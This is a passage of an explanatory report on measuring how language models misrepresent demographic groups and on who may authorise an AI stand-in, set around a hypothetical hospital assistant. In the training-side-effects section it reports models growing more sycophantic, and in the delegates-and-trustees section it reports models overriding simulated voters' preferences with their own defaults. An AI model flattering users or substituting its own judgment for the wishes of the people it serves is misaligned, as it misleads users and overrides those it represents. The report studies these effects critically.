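Both methods used the same small model, so larger ones may do better. The test also describes only groups, so it can show that groups which value family highly also tend to respect authority, but not whether the same individuals hold both views. To test that, the hospital would need each patient's full set of answers and have to make the model complete whole questionnaires, with each answer depending on the earlier ones. Williams and colleagues suggest this as an extension.

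*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports that its personas almost completely failed to reproduce the clusters of similar respondents found in the human data, in all nine subject areas and with every kind of persona. They did best on questions with little disagreement and for people with common patterns of answers. A patient with an unusual combination of views is therefore among those a persona is most likely to get wrong.

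### Spread within groups and distance between them

To detect flattening, the evaluator divides the model's standard deviation within a group by the members' own:

spread ratio = SD_model / SD_human.

A ratio below 1 means the model shows too little disagreement. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the unsteered model's answers already varied less than people's, and persona prompts reduced the variety further. OpinionGPT often showed more disagreement than there was. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove a good match. A group divided evenly between scores of 4 and 8 can have the same mean and standard deviation as a group whose scores form a bell curve around 6, so the evaluator should also look at the full distribution.

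To detect exaggeration, the evaluator compares the distances between group averages:

gap ratio = (distance between groups in the model) / (distance between the same groups of people).

A gap ratio above 1 means that the model exaggerates the difference between the groups. The evaluator also has to check the direction of the difference, because a model that swaps two groups' values has a gap ratio of exactly 1.

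Take the earlier scores from 1 to 10 for how much patients want their family told first. Suppose a model gives averages of 6.5 for members and 4.5 for other patients, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. With equal numbers of members and other patients, and scores that follow normal distributions, the comparison looks like this:

| | Patients | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 5.5 | 5.5 |
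| Members' average | 6 | 6.5 |
| Other patients' average | 5 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 2 | 1 |
| Variation that religion explains | 6% | 50% |
| Members scoring below 5 | 31% | 7% |
| Chance that a random member outscores a random non-member | 64% | 92% |

The overall average is exactly right, and each group's average is off by only half a point. But with a spread ratio of 0.5 and a gap ratio of 2, the model makes a weak tendency look almost like a rule. Someone who learned about these patients from the model would expect a member to score higher than a non-member more than nine times out of ten, and would then meet far more members with low scores than she expected.

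The share of variation that the label explains rises with either error, so it can reveal a problem without showing which error caused it. Either halving the spread within groups or doubling the gap between them would have raised the share from 6% to 20%. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) uses this measure on American survey data. People's political views explained about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% among people and up to 67% in a model. The paper concludes that models stereotype groups instead of flattening them, but by "flatten" it means erasing differences between groups. A model that made members of each group too alike could also produce these figures, so they do not rule out flattening within groups.

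Sampling error makes the gap ratio very imprecise when a group is small. If the hospital surveys 50 members and 300 other patients, the one-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. A measured gap ratio of 2 is then compatible with a true ratio from about 1.25 to 5.

With more than two groups, the evaluator can measure how far each one is from the average of them all. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, do this for countries. Cultural divergence, CD, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a country's answers and the average of all the countries' answers, averaged over countries and questions. Their score is

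CDP = CD_model / CD_human.

A score of 100% means that the model's countries are as far apart as the real ones. Chae and colleagues call lower scores flattening and higher scores caricature. Flattening here means that countries look too alike, not that people within a country do.

Researchers simulated 300 respondents per country with four open models and three kinds of prompt. When the prompt gave only the country, the scores ranged from 184% to 501%. Detailed personas, with occupations, personalities and beliefs, gave scores between 14% and 59%. These personas matched individual countries' answers best in six of eight comparisons, but made the countries too alike in all eight. The researchers drew the personas' attributes from the same list for every country, which may partly explain the similarity.

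The percentages overstate how far the groups have moved. When Chae and colleagues shrank each country's deviation from the average by 20% in the human data, the score fell to 62%. When they enlarged the deviations by half, it rose to between 231% and 254%. The score is therefore roughly proportional to the square of the deviation, so a score of 501% means countries are a little more than twice as far apart as they should be, not five times.

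The same experiment shows that differences between groups can disappear without noticeably increasing the distance between each country and its model, so an evaluator can't rely on that distance. Erasing all differences between countries produced an error only 9.3% as large as the models' typical error on the values survey, and 2.3% as large on a personality test.

Chae and colleagues point out that their score would not detect two countries swapping places. Wu and Bodhwani's reversed groups would score 100%, and the distance for the whole population would be zero. Only two of the tests so far would detect the error, either by comparing each group with its own members or by checking the direction of the gap.

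### Questions that both groups answer alike

The gap ratio breaks down when two groups agree, because the human gap in the denominator is close to zero. On these questions the evaluator should look at the model's gap itself:

invented difference = average of |model's average for members − model's average for other patients|,

taken over all the questions on which the two groups of people agree. It should be close to zero. If patients of every religion give the same score for wanting pain relief explained, and the assistant puts members two points lower, it has invented a difference.

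The hospital first has to establish that the groups agree. A statistically insignificant difference doesn't show this, because a small survey can miss real differences. The hospital should decide how small a difference it would ignore, say half a point, and keep only questions where the difference, plus or minus its margin of error, stays within that limit. With 50 members and 300 others, the margin is 0.6 points, so no question could qualify. With 300 in each group, the margin is 0.32 points, so questions with nearly identical averages would qualify.

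For free text, the evaluator can use a classifier to predict which group each answer represents, as Zhao and colleagues did with the inkblots. If the classifier is right half the time on patients' answers and 80% of the time on the assistant's, the assistant is making the groups sound more different than they are. The evaluator should first remove explicit mentions of religion, which would make the groups too easy to identify.

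### Whether the model portrays individuals

A model can pass all of these tests and still describe each person as an average member of her group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests seven language models for this, using 1,000 people from the World Values Survey and 55 questions, five from each of eleven subject areas. The models answered the questions first with no information about the person, then with a profile of facts such as age, education, occupation and continent, and finally with a conversation in place of the profile.

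Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between a model's 55 answers and the person's own. To measure homogenisation, they counted the people for whom

‖model's answers − group's typical answers‖ < ‖person's own answers − group's typical answers‖.

The homogenisation rate is the share of people whom the model places closer to their group's typical answers than they really are. The typical answers are the group's median answers to each question, and the bars stand for the distance between two sets of answers. For comparison, the researchers replaced each person's answers with those of another member of the same group. The replacements were closer to the typical answers than the person's own about 50% of the time.

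Profiles raised accuracy for five of the seven models. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rose from 0.584 to 0.613, and its homogenisation rate was 80.8%. To check that the models were following the groups rather than just giving moderate answers, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the homogenisation rate. For the same five models, the rate was significantly higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones on all six attributes tested. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the other two models, became less accurate with a profile but still homogenised 69.4% of people.

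The models had different faults, as four of them show:

| Model | Accuracy without and with a profile | Homogenisation rate with a profile | Spread ratio | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584, 0.613 | 80.8% | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558, 0.617 | 83.2% | 0.57 | 1.46 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400, 0.614 | 66.9% | 1.04 | 1.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510, 0.494 | 28.0% | 0.58 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.1 made people within a group too alike but kept the groups about as far apart as they really are. QwQ-32B did nearly the reverse. Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate of the seven models, both flattened differences within groups and exaggerated differences between them.

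Zhong and colleagues call this behaviour stereotyping, in the sense of applying a group's typical answers to individuals regardless of the evidence about them. Their measurements support that description, but they don't show that a model is wrong about the group. The best single prediction from a label is the group average, as the hospital's scores showed earlier, so any good predictor that has only a profile must give less varied answers than people do. A program that identified each group's typical answers perfectly, and assigned them to every member of that group, would have a homogenisation rate of almost 100%.

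The 50% baseline is therefore the wrong target for a predictor. Suppose each member's answers are the group's average answers plus independent individual differences, and the average answers correlate 0.6 with a typical member's. Two typical members' answers would then correlate only 0.36 with each other (0.6 squared). Using one member's real answers to predict another's would remove the homogenisation, but the predictions would be much worse than those from the group average.

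A spread ratio of 0.55 is not obviously too low either. If a profile explains a share R² of the variation within a group, the best predictions have a spread ratio of √R². If R² were 10%, that ratio would be 0.32, and GPT-5.1's answers would vary more than the best predictions. A fairer baseline would be a simple statistical model that predicts people's answers from the same profiles. If the language model is less accurate than that model, it is using the profile badly. If the two are equally accurate, the profile doesn't contain enough information to portray individuals, and a better language model won't help much.

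The conversation results need the same caution. Zhong and colleagues had one model play each person in a chat of up to five turns about careers or investments, and the seven models read the chat before answering the survey. Homogenisation fell for all seven, including from 80.8% to 32.4% for GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1's accuracy also fell, to 0.539 after career chats and 0.574 after investment chats, both lower than when it had no information about the person. Its answers were further from the group's typical answers but no closer to the individual's, and random errors would have the same effect. Llama-3.1-8B's low homogenisation rate may have a similar explanation, since it was the least accurate model when given a profile.

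The researchers also tested the models on 80 real conversations from Kirk and colleagues' dataset. Three of four models again moved away from the groups' typical answers, but this test measured only that distance, not whether the answers suited the people better. Conversations about careers and investments may also reveal little about the values in the survey. A conversation about how a patient's father learned of his cancer would tell the assistant much more about who she wants to be told first.

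Adding personal facts does not always make a model treat someone as an individual, either. When Zhong and colleagues added statements about a person's values to the profile they gave GPT-5.1 (for example, that she strongly values family), homogenisation rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They regard this result as preliminary because the statements came from the person's own survey answers and overlap with group membership. The hospital should still check that adding a patient's own words to her record makes the assistant's answers more accurate for her.

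The harm from a high homogenisation rate depends on the task. When an administrator asks how many family rooms to build, answers close to the group average do little harm if the average is right. But if the assistant relies on the group average to write "she would want her sons told", it attributes the majority's wish to a woman who may not share it.

### What else the training changed

Training a model to answer like a group can affect its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested for changes in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They adapted four models to 13 American groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They did this with each of three methods, persona prompting, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which produced 156 adapted models.

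The training data came from opinion surveys, and for each question the researchers rewarded the answer that most members of the group chose. They then asked questions that revealed nothing about the user's group. Some were factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. Others were online posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. For each of seven measures of sycophancy, they calculated

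shift = score after adaptation − score before adaptation.

DPO changed the models' sycophancy differently for each group. Three of the four original models became more affirming towards the people who wrote the posts when trained on Democrats' answers, and all four became less affirming when trained on Republicans' answers. The models trained on Democrats' answers also became less likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged.

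Because some measures rose while others fell, averaging them hid much of the change. The average shift was twice as large when direction was ignored as when rises and falls were allowed to cancel out. Nine of the 52 models trained with DPO would have looked unchanged on the combined score, even though each had moved by more than a standard deviation on at least one measure.

Some of these changes are not sycophancy in the ordinary sense. A model that affirms someone who posts about family duties may be sycophantic, or it may have learned from the survey data to agree with them. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and say the measures based on factual questions are easier to interpret. They trained each model only once, so some differences between groups may come from random variation in training.

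The intended improvement was unequal too. The same amount of training raised agreement with women's most common answers about three times as much as with men's. The gap between Democrats and Republicans roughly doubled, because the models already matched Democrats better and then gained more from training on their answers. It is also useful to test whether the model has moved towards the target group or just towards popular opinions. On questions where groups' most common answers differed, the original models picked the target group's answer 29.1% of the time. After DPO they picked it 40.6% of the time and another group's answer 28.0%, so much of the gain was specific to the target group.

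For the hospital, this means testing the assistant on matters unrelated to religion, both before and after training. If a son insists on the wrong dose of his mother's painkiller, an assistant trained on the minority's answers about family should correct him as often as it did before. The hospital should report each measure separately and repeat the training to see whether the changes recur.

### Asking members to review the result

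Wu and Bodhwani note that matching how often people give an answer doesn't show that a model has recovered their reasons for giving it. These measurements also wouldn't detect when a model portrays a group as outsiders see it, which Wang and colleagues found in models' answers. Members of the group can recognise such a portrayal, especially if they see several outputs and have time to explain what is wrong.

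*Back to the Communities* (2025) sets out a procedure for images that would also work for text. Each reviewer first writes a short statement about who they are and how they belong to the culture. They generate at least three images from the same prompt, because a single image can't show how varied the model's portrayals are. They write down their reactions to each image, then meet to compare those reactions. The hospital might show each reviewer several of the assistant's answers to the nurse's question. A devoted eldest son in one answer may be harmless, but if he appears in all of them, the assistant is relying on a stock character.

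As with raters, private judgments should come before any discussion. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), members of five African communities each rated 40 AI-generated stories about their own community. Before the rating, the researchers spent an hour discussing examples with them to explain the task, which may have made the ratings more alike. After the rating, they ran three focus groups per community to ask about agreements and disagreements, starting with stories that most reviewers had judged alike. They recruited through community networks, so the ratings can't show how common an objection is in each community.

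Members can also help decide what counts as a fault, since they may have views on which depictions of a custom they want even when a model can describe it perfectly. For *TALES* (2025), researchers worked with people from across India to develop a taxonomy of cultural misrepresentations in AI-generated stories, which expert annotators then applied to a larger set. A fairly small number of detailed conversations can guide many later checks this way. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) suggests a first step that takes less work, in which a language model drafts the criteria and members check whether they make sense. If members would have written very different criteria, the developers need to involve them more deeply.

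Reviewers will sometimes disagree about a portrayal, and the hospital should find out why before it counts votes. Suppose the assistant describes a daughter interpreting for her mother during a consultation. One reviewer says families no longer do this because the hospital provides interpreters. The hospital can check her claim against its records. Another says it happens in her congregation, while a third has never seen it. Both may be right about their own experience, and a survey can show how common the practice is.

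A fourth reviewer may agree that the practice is common but object to the assistant presenting it as normal, because daughters then feel obliged to follow it. No survey can settle this disagreement. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) reports similar disagreements about images, in which people differed over what an image represents and what it should represent, not over facts some of them lacked. Workshops brought these disagreements into the open and helped resolve some of them, which a benchmark score could not have done.

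If the reviewers still disagree after talking, the hospital should keep their individual ratings and reasons, because an average of 3 out of 5 could mean that everyone found the portrayal passable or that half liked it and half found it insulting. The hospital may be able to show both versions and say who objects to each. Often it can avoid the problem by leaving the portrayal out, since the assistant doesn't need to describe a typical family to tell the nurse to ask this patient whom she wants in the room.

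## Who authorises a stand-in, and who can correct it

Suppose the assistant passes all these tests, and members who review its replies recognise themselves in them. The hospital then has to save money, and its managers ask the assistant whether the minority would give up its family rooms in return for more interpreters. The assistant correctly estimates that 70% of members would accept, but the members still haven't agreed to anything.

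Theories of elected office, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, emphasise authorisation (people gave the representative her power) and accountability (they can make her answer for how she uses it). Accurate prediction provides neither, so even a pollster who predicts an election perfectly can't cast anyone's vote. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, argues that a model trained to maximise the approval of a pool of raters is aligned with that procedure, which may not be just. Neuman also suggests that a model might reason more impartially than people do because it has no class, race or nationality of its own. That would be a reason to ask for its advice, but it wouldn't authorise the model to bargain for people who never appointed it.

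### Stand-ins in participatory projects

Projects that aim to involve the people affected often end up using a stand-in for them. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) analysed 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI systems, and interviewed 12 of their authors. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and in 47 they relied on assumptions about people's backgrounds. Six projects built relationships with communities and used those relationships to help decide who took part.

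The participants had little power over the projects they joined. Eight projects let them shape the system's scope and purpose, and eight let them influence the model, for example its features or decision thresholds. None let them reject AI as a solution. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 involved them only once.

Delgado and colleagues describe three kinds of stand-in. The first is a person the team chooses because they resemble the people affected or are familiar with them. Teachers stood in for children in one project and actors for patients in another. An interviewee from industry turned to colleagues with the right background, but admitted that technology workers are unusual in other ways. The second is a design specialist who talks to the participants and reports back to the engineers. One researcher said that these specialists talked to participants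 a lot, but that researchers like them hardly got to. The third is a model that learns a person's preferences and then votes on that person's behalf. An interviewee whose project allocated resources defended this on the grounds that nobody can vote a hundred times a day.

Each kind of stand-in has its own risk. Teams that choose people for their likeness to a group tend to miss its more marginalised members, a form of selection bias. Specialists may unintentionally amplify some voices and leave out others. Models go out of date, and in the resource project this began before the training data were complete. Some participants first wanted resources near their own homes, but after comparing cases they wondered whether poverty and income should matter more. A model that learns equally from all their comparisons mixes their initial thoughts with their later ones.

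The 80 papers come mostly from computing conferences, and Delgado and colleagues give examples of each kind of stand-in rather than counts, so the study can't show how common each kind is. They don't think every project has to hand control to its participants. But they reject several interviewees' view that any participation is better than none, because token consultation can reinforce existing inequalities or crowd out more meaningful consultation.

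### How an audience makes a representative

Nobody elected these stand-ins, but other people acted on what they said. The philosopher Wendy Salkin uses the term "informal political representatives" for people who speak or act for a group on matters of public concern without being selected by an election or other systematic procedure. In *Speaking for Others* (2024), she argues that an audience gives them this role. For example, a woman who complains about her own street at a council meeting becomes her neighbourhood's representative if the councillors treat her complaint as the neighbourhood's.

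Salkin lists four ways in which an audience can do this:

- it treats what the person says or does as though the group had said or done it;
- it treats her as a credible source on the group's values, interests or preferences;
- it relies on her testimony to learn what members want;
- it invites her to stand in for members where their interests are at stake.

A person can become a stand-in for a group before a particular audience without seeking the role or even knowing about it, and she holds it only for that audience in that context. In 1895, Rufus Bullock, a former governor of Georgia, introduced the educator Booker T. Washington to an audience of Black and white southerners as a representative of "Negro enterprise and Negro civilization". Washington called agitation for social equality an extreme folly and promised white southerners the patient help of his race. Even W. E. B. Du Bois,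 one of his most persistent critics, described him as the one recognised spokesman of ten million people.

Washington had what Salkin calls the power to influence, the capacity to shape what an audience believes about a group. A representative can have this power without the group's authorisation, but she cannot make concessions that bind the group unless it has authorised her. Authorisation also gives her more discretion and can entitle her to criticise members who don't keep a commitment she made for them. The hospital's managers could therefore use the 70% estimate to decide whether to propose a bargain, but only the members, or somebody they had authorised, could accept it.

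Salkin also gives representatives of oppressed or marginalised groups two sets of duties. They must consult the people they represent, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. They must also use their influence against the injustice the group faces. The duties can conflict, for instance when a campaign would be more effective if its leaders hid a disagreement. In an earlier article, *Democracy within, justice without* (2021), Salkin gives priority to the duties towards members unless a special justification exists for departing from them.

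The audience also has duties. Before treating someone as a group's voice, it should conclude that she probably knows enough, that she is willing, and that the group has authorised her or would authorise her. It should also check for standing reasons against giving her the role, and be able to answer any it finds. Salkin admits that these conditions are hard to meet.

### One adviser, one charity, one model

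Suppose the woman on the hospital's design team mentions over lunch that she would want her sons told first. The developer writes "the community prefers family first" in the design notes and makes it the assistant's default. She now represents the minority without knowing it. *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (Salkin, 2021) distinguishes such unwitting representatives from unwilling ones, who have the role despite their protests.

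The developer should have asked the patient whether she was willing to speak for other patients, and she might have replied that she knew only her own congregation. Once she learns of the role, she may have a duty to disavow it, since the software repeats her remark to every nurse. Salkin allows people to refuse the duties of a role they never wanted if the burden is excessive, or if the audience's reasons for choosing them are demeaning. An adviser has good grounds to refuse if the hospital expects her to consult hundreds of patients in her spare time.

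A charity that supports the relatives of dying patients would be more willing and probably better informed. Its members may have authorised it to speak for them, but they are relatives, not patients. If the developer treats the charity as speaking for the patients, it creates two of the dangers that Salkin describes. One is occlusion, in which a representative draws attention to herself or to some members at the expense of others. The other is displacement, in which she takes the place of somebody more suitable. Critics of the singer Bono complained that world leaders treated him as the representative of Africa's poor and so didn't invite the poor themselves. A hospital that has heard from the charity may likewise feel that it has already consulted the minority.

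Salkin's theory is about people and organisations, so applying it to software takes an extra step. Nurses who rely on the assistant to learn what these patients want treat it much as they would a spokesman, so it can shape their beliefs in the same way. But a model can't accept the role, resign from it or owe anyone an apology, so a representative's duties have to fall on the people who built and deployed it. They need to take these duties more seriously than a human spokesman would, because the assistant's account reaches every ward at once. Salkin thinks rival representatives can keep one another in check, since any number of people can hold an informal role. But patients can't contradict a reply that only the nurse sees, as they could a spokesman's claim at a public meeting.

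Salkin sorts the complaints of represented people by whether they concern the content of what the representative said, the procedure or the use of power. Applied to the assistant, five of them show how much a better statistical match can achieve:

| Complaint | What a patient might object to | Would more accurate figures answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misdescription (content) | The assistant tells nurses that all these patients want the family told first | Yes |
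| Failure to consult (procedure) | Nobody asked the patients before the hospital installed it | No |
| Occlusion (power) | It presents the relatives' worries as the patients' own | Partly, if the new figures come from patients |
| Displacement (power) | The hospital stopped inviting patients to meetings because it had the assistant | No, and they may make it worse |
| Concession (power) | Managers took its estimate as consent to close the family rooms | No |

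Figures that are more accurate may worsen displacement because they give managers a better excuse not to invite anyone.

### Delegates and trustees

A representative also needs to know whether to follow members' wishes or her own judgment. A delegate does what the people she represents would do, while a trustee does what she thinks is best for them. Edmund Burke took the trustee's view in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgment as well as his work.

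Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested language models in both roles. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, and then had four models vote for these people on contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and on five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they scored how good a yes and a no would be for that person, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. A formula then combined the scores:

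U(α) = Σ α^t u_t, with t running from 0 to 5.

Here u_t is the score for period t, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the future. The trustee votes for the option with the higher total. Suppose a yes scores 60 in the first period and 40 in each of the other five, while a no scores 50 in all six. If α is 0, only the first period counts and the trustee votes yes, by 60 to 50. If α is 1, it votes no, by 300 to 260. The researchers varied α, the wording of the prompts and the model, and tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term score.

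They compared the votes with each model's default, meaning the answer it gave without a biography. These defaults leaned liberal on the contested policies. When the trustees gave most weight to the long term, their votes moved towards the defaults, from 63% agreement to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92% on average across the models. The shift was very uneven:

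| Imaginary voters | Delegate votes matching the model's default | Long-term trustee votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The trustees therefore mostly displaced the views attributed to Republicans and people on low incomes. This is partly because the votes delegates cast on behalf of Democrats already matched the defaults 92% of the time and had almost no room to move closer. That difference in initial agreement is also why the result matters, since the people who disagree most with a model have the most to lose when it decides what is good for them.

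Trusteeship also had a benefit. On the topics with expert consensus, agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87% for the Republican profiles and from 79% to 88% for the low-income ones, although GPT-4o mini became slightly less aligned with experts overall. All the voters were imaginary, so the experiment can't show whether the delegates predicted real people's votes correctly or whether the trustees served anyone's interests. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge this and want developers to tell users when a system puts its own judgment before their preferences.

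No expert consensus can settle who should hear a diagnosis first. If the assistant favours the patient's autonomy by default, then as a trustee it might conclude that the 60% who want the family told first would be better off hearing the news themselves. It would then be imposing the dominant norm in the name of their welfare. Salkin's account adds two reasons against trusteeship here. A trustee uses more discretion than a delegate, so needs stronger authorisation. And if others once justified oppressing a group by claiming that its members couldn't govern themselves, there is a strong presumption that outsiders who speak for it, however expert, should defer to its members. In Salkin's view, an outsider can overcome this presumption only with the group's authorisation and in active conversation with its members.

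### Remedies and the people they strengthen

The most direct remedy would be for the minority to authorise the hospital to describe its views to staff, on named questions and for a fixed purpose, while reserving the right to make concessions. But whoever grants this mandate gains power over the other members. If the council grants it, its chairman and the congregations he listens to gain that power. Salkin cites the historian Barbara Ransby's criticism of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, a civil rights organisation that many people regarded as speaking for all Black southerners. Its founders concentrated on voting and on dignified treatment in public places, while many sharecroppers could barely afford a bus fare.

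A vote of all the patients would take power from the chairman and give it to the 60% majority. A mandate that covers procedure, such as asking every patient at admission, is therefore safer than one that covers the answer. No mandate from the group should allow the assistant to say what a particular patient wants, because only she can authorise that.

The hospital could also publish dissent. Whenever the assistant describes the minority's view, it would add how many members disagree and their reasons, much as a court publishes the opinions of outvoted judges. This helps the 40%, especially those who can write a persuasive statement, but it could also expose them. In a small congregation, relatives may recognise the woman who wrote that she doesn't want her brother to hear first, so the hospital should let people dissent anonymously and combine statements that could identify someone.

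Developers should also publish their disagreements with the people they consult. Peter and Devlin (2025) report in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that Anthropic adopted in its later models only one of the principles the American public voted for in the collective constitution project. The company may have had good reasons, but the participants had no power to demand them. A published list of accepted and rejected proposals would let participants see which decisions to contest, though it wouldn't give them a veto.

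If the assistant has recorded a patient's wishes wrongly, she should be able to change them at once, without anybody's approval. A claim about the whole minority needs a slower procedure, because the loudest objector may be wrong about the others. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, propose that systems record why they took on a given role, what they assumed and whether anyone contested it, and that developers revise the role when the people concerned report misrepresentation. This design, which they have not yet tested, would give most influence to people who know that the record exists and have time to read it, so the hospital should also accept complaints by telephone, in the patients' languages, and from people who have never used the assistant.

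If the hospital keeps patients' answers in a separate file that the assistant consults, it can delete one person's answers immediately when that person withdraws. If it has already trained the model on those answers, deleting them from the file doesn't remove their influence on the model, and the hospital may have to train it again. Withdrawals also change the balance of the remaining answers. If half of the 40% who want to hear first withdraw, "family first" rises from 60% to 75%, so people who leave because they feel misrepresented would make the group look more united. The hospital should report how many people have withdrawn and warn readers that the remaining answers may be skewed.

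The council could ask to withdraw the whole group's data. This would give it bargaining power over the developer, but the assistant would then apply the dominant norm to patients who never asked to withdraw. The hospital could respect the withdrawal by having the assistant say nothing about the group's preferences and prompt the nurse to ask the patient.

Expiry dates deal with models that go out of date. Suppose that each year a fifth of the minority's patients leave and new ones replace them, and that only 40% of the newcomers want the family told first. After t years, the share among all of them is

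0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8^t.

After three years the share has fallen from 60% to about 50%, even if no individual has changed her mind. An assistant that still reports 60% is describing the group as it was three years ago. If both the figures and the mandate expire after two years, newcomers and people who lost the last vote get a chance to change the result. But repeated consultations favour members who have the energy to attend them, and dying patients seldom do. The hospital should decide in advance what happens if nobody renews the mandate, because the expiry date has no effect if the old default simply continues.

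The last remedy is for the community to control the data. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to AI*, argue that people produce data together through social life and should own and manage it collectively. They mention local data trusts, in which trustees look after data for the people concerned. They contrast an individual's right to have an output explained or corrected with a community's power to shape a system's aims, its use of data and the risks it may take.

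Māori data sovereignty is an established example. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network in New Zealand, holds that Māori should govern data that come from Māori or concern their people, language, culture or environment. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has put this into practice. It collected recordings of the Māori language to build speech recognition and kept control of them under a guardianship-based licence instead of releasing them for anyone to use. A company that wants such data has to negotiate with an organisation that answers to Māori and can refuse.

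This gives power to iwi (tribes) and to organisations that have lawyers and engineers. Māori who live far from their iwi, or don't know which one is theirs, may have less influence. Under the network's 2018 principles, the rights of individuals should be balanced with those of their groups, and collective rights will prevail in some contexts. That may be reasonable for a language, which nobody can keep alive alone, but it is much harder to accept when a patient wants to hear her own diagnosis.

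The hospital can't simply copy the arrangement, because Māori have a treaty with the Crown and their own institutions, while the minority's council may have no comparable claim to authority over everyone who ticked a box on a form. If the council controlled the survey data, it could also suppress the finding that 40% of patients want to hear first. The hospital could let the council decide which companies may use the data and for what purpose, but have an independent trustee hold the answers and publish the totals without needing the council's approval. Each patient would keep control of her own record.

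### Groups with nobody to ask

Many groups have no council. Patients with the same rare illness may never have met, and nobody can call a meeting of everyone over 80. A developer may therefore reply that these groups cannot authorise anyone, and that insisting on authorisation would leave them unrepresented.

A formal mandate is often out of reach, as the reply says, but authorisation comes in degrees. Salkin describes representation as more or less formal depending on four things that can vary separately: how people authorise the representative, how clearly the group's membership is defined, how they can hold her to account, and which written rules govern her conduct. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, had no official procedure for appointing Martin Luther King Jr. during the bus boycott, but Salkin argues that they authorised him informally and ratified what he did. A hospital could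 do something similar by drawing patients by lot from its register, showing them what the assistant tells nurses about them, and asking whether they approve. Their approval wouldn't bind other patients, but it would be better than none, and if they refuse, the hospital shouldn't use the description.

A developer might try to skip even this step by having the model predict the group's answer. Salkin's test for audiences accepts a representative whom the group would authorise, and the model could predict that 80% of patients would authorise it. But this uses the model as evidence for its own authority, and any error in how it represents the patients would carry over into the prediction. Even a correct prediction would only help to justify listening to the model, without giving it the power to concede anything on the patients' behalf.

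A stand-in with less authorisation should do less. With none, the assistant could still pass on survey results with their dates and prompt the nurse to ask the patient. It shouldn't speak in the first person as a member of the group, negotiate, or set a default that patients have to argue against. Developers can make up for some of the missing authority by consulting several organisations that disagree, though members who belong to none of them would still depend on the random draw.

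Some groups exist only because outsiders classify people together. Salkin's example is people who "look Muslim", who may share only the treatment they get and the wish for it to stop. A good representative of such people would tell the audience that it was wrong to pick them out as a group. A persona prompt can't do this, because it assumes the category. If the hospital's form had put several unrelated traditions under one heading, the patients' most important correction might be to remove the heading. They would have had no way to propose that if the developer had asked them only to improve the description.
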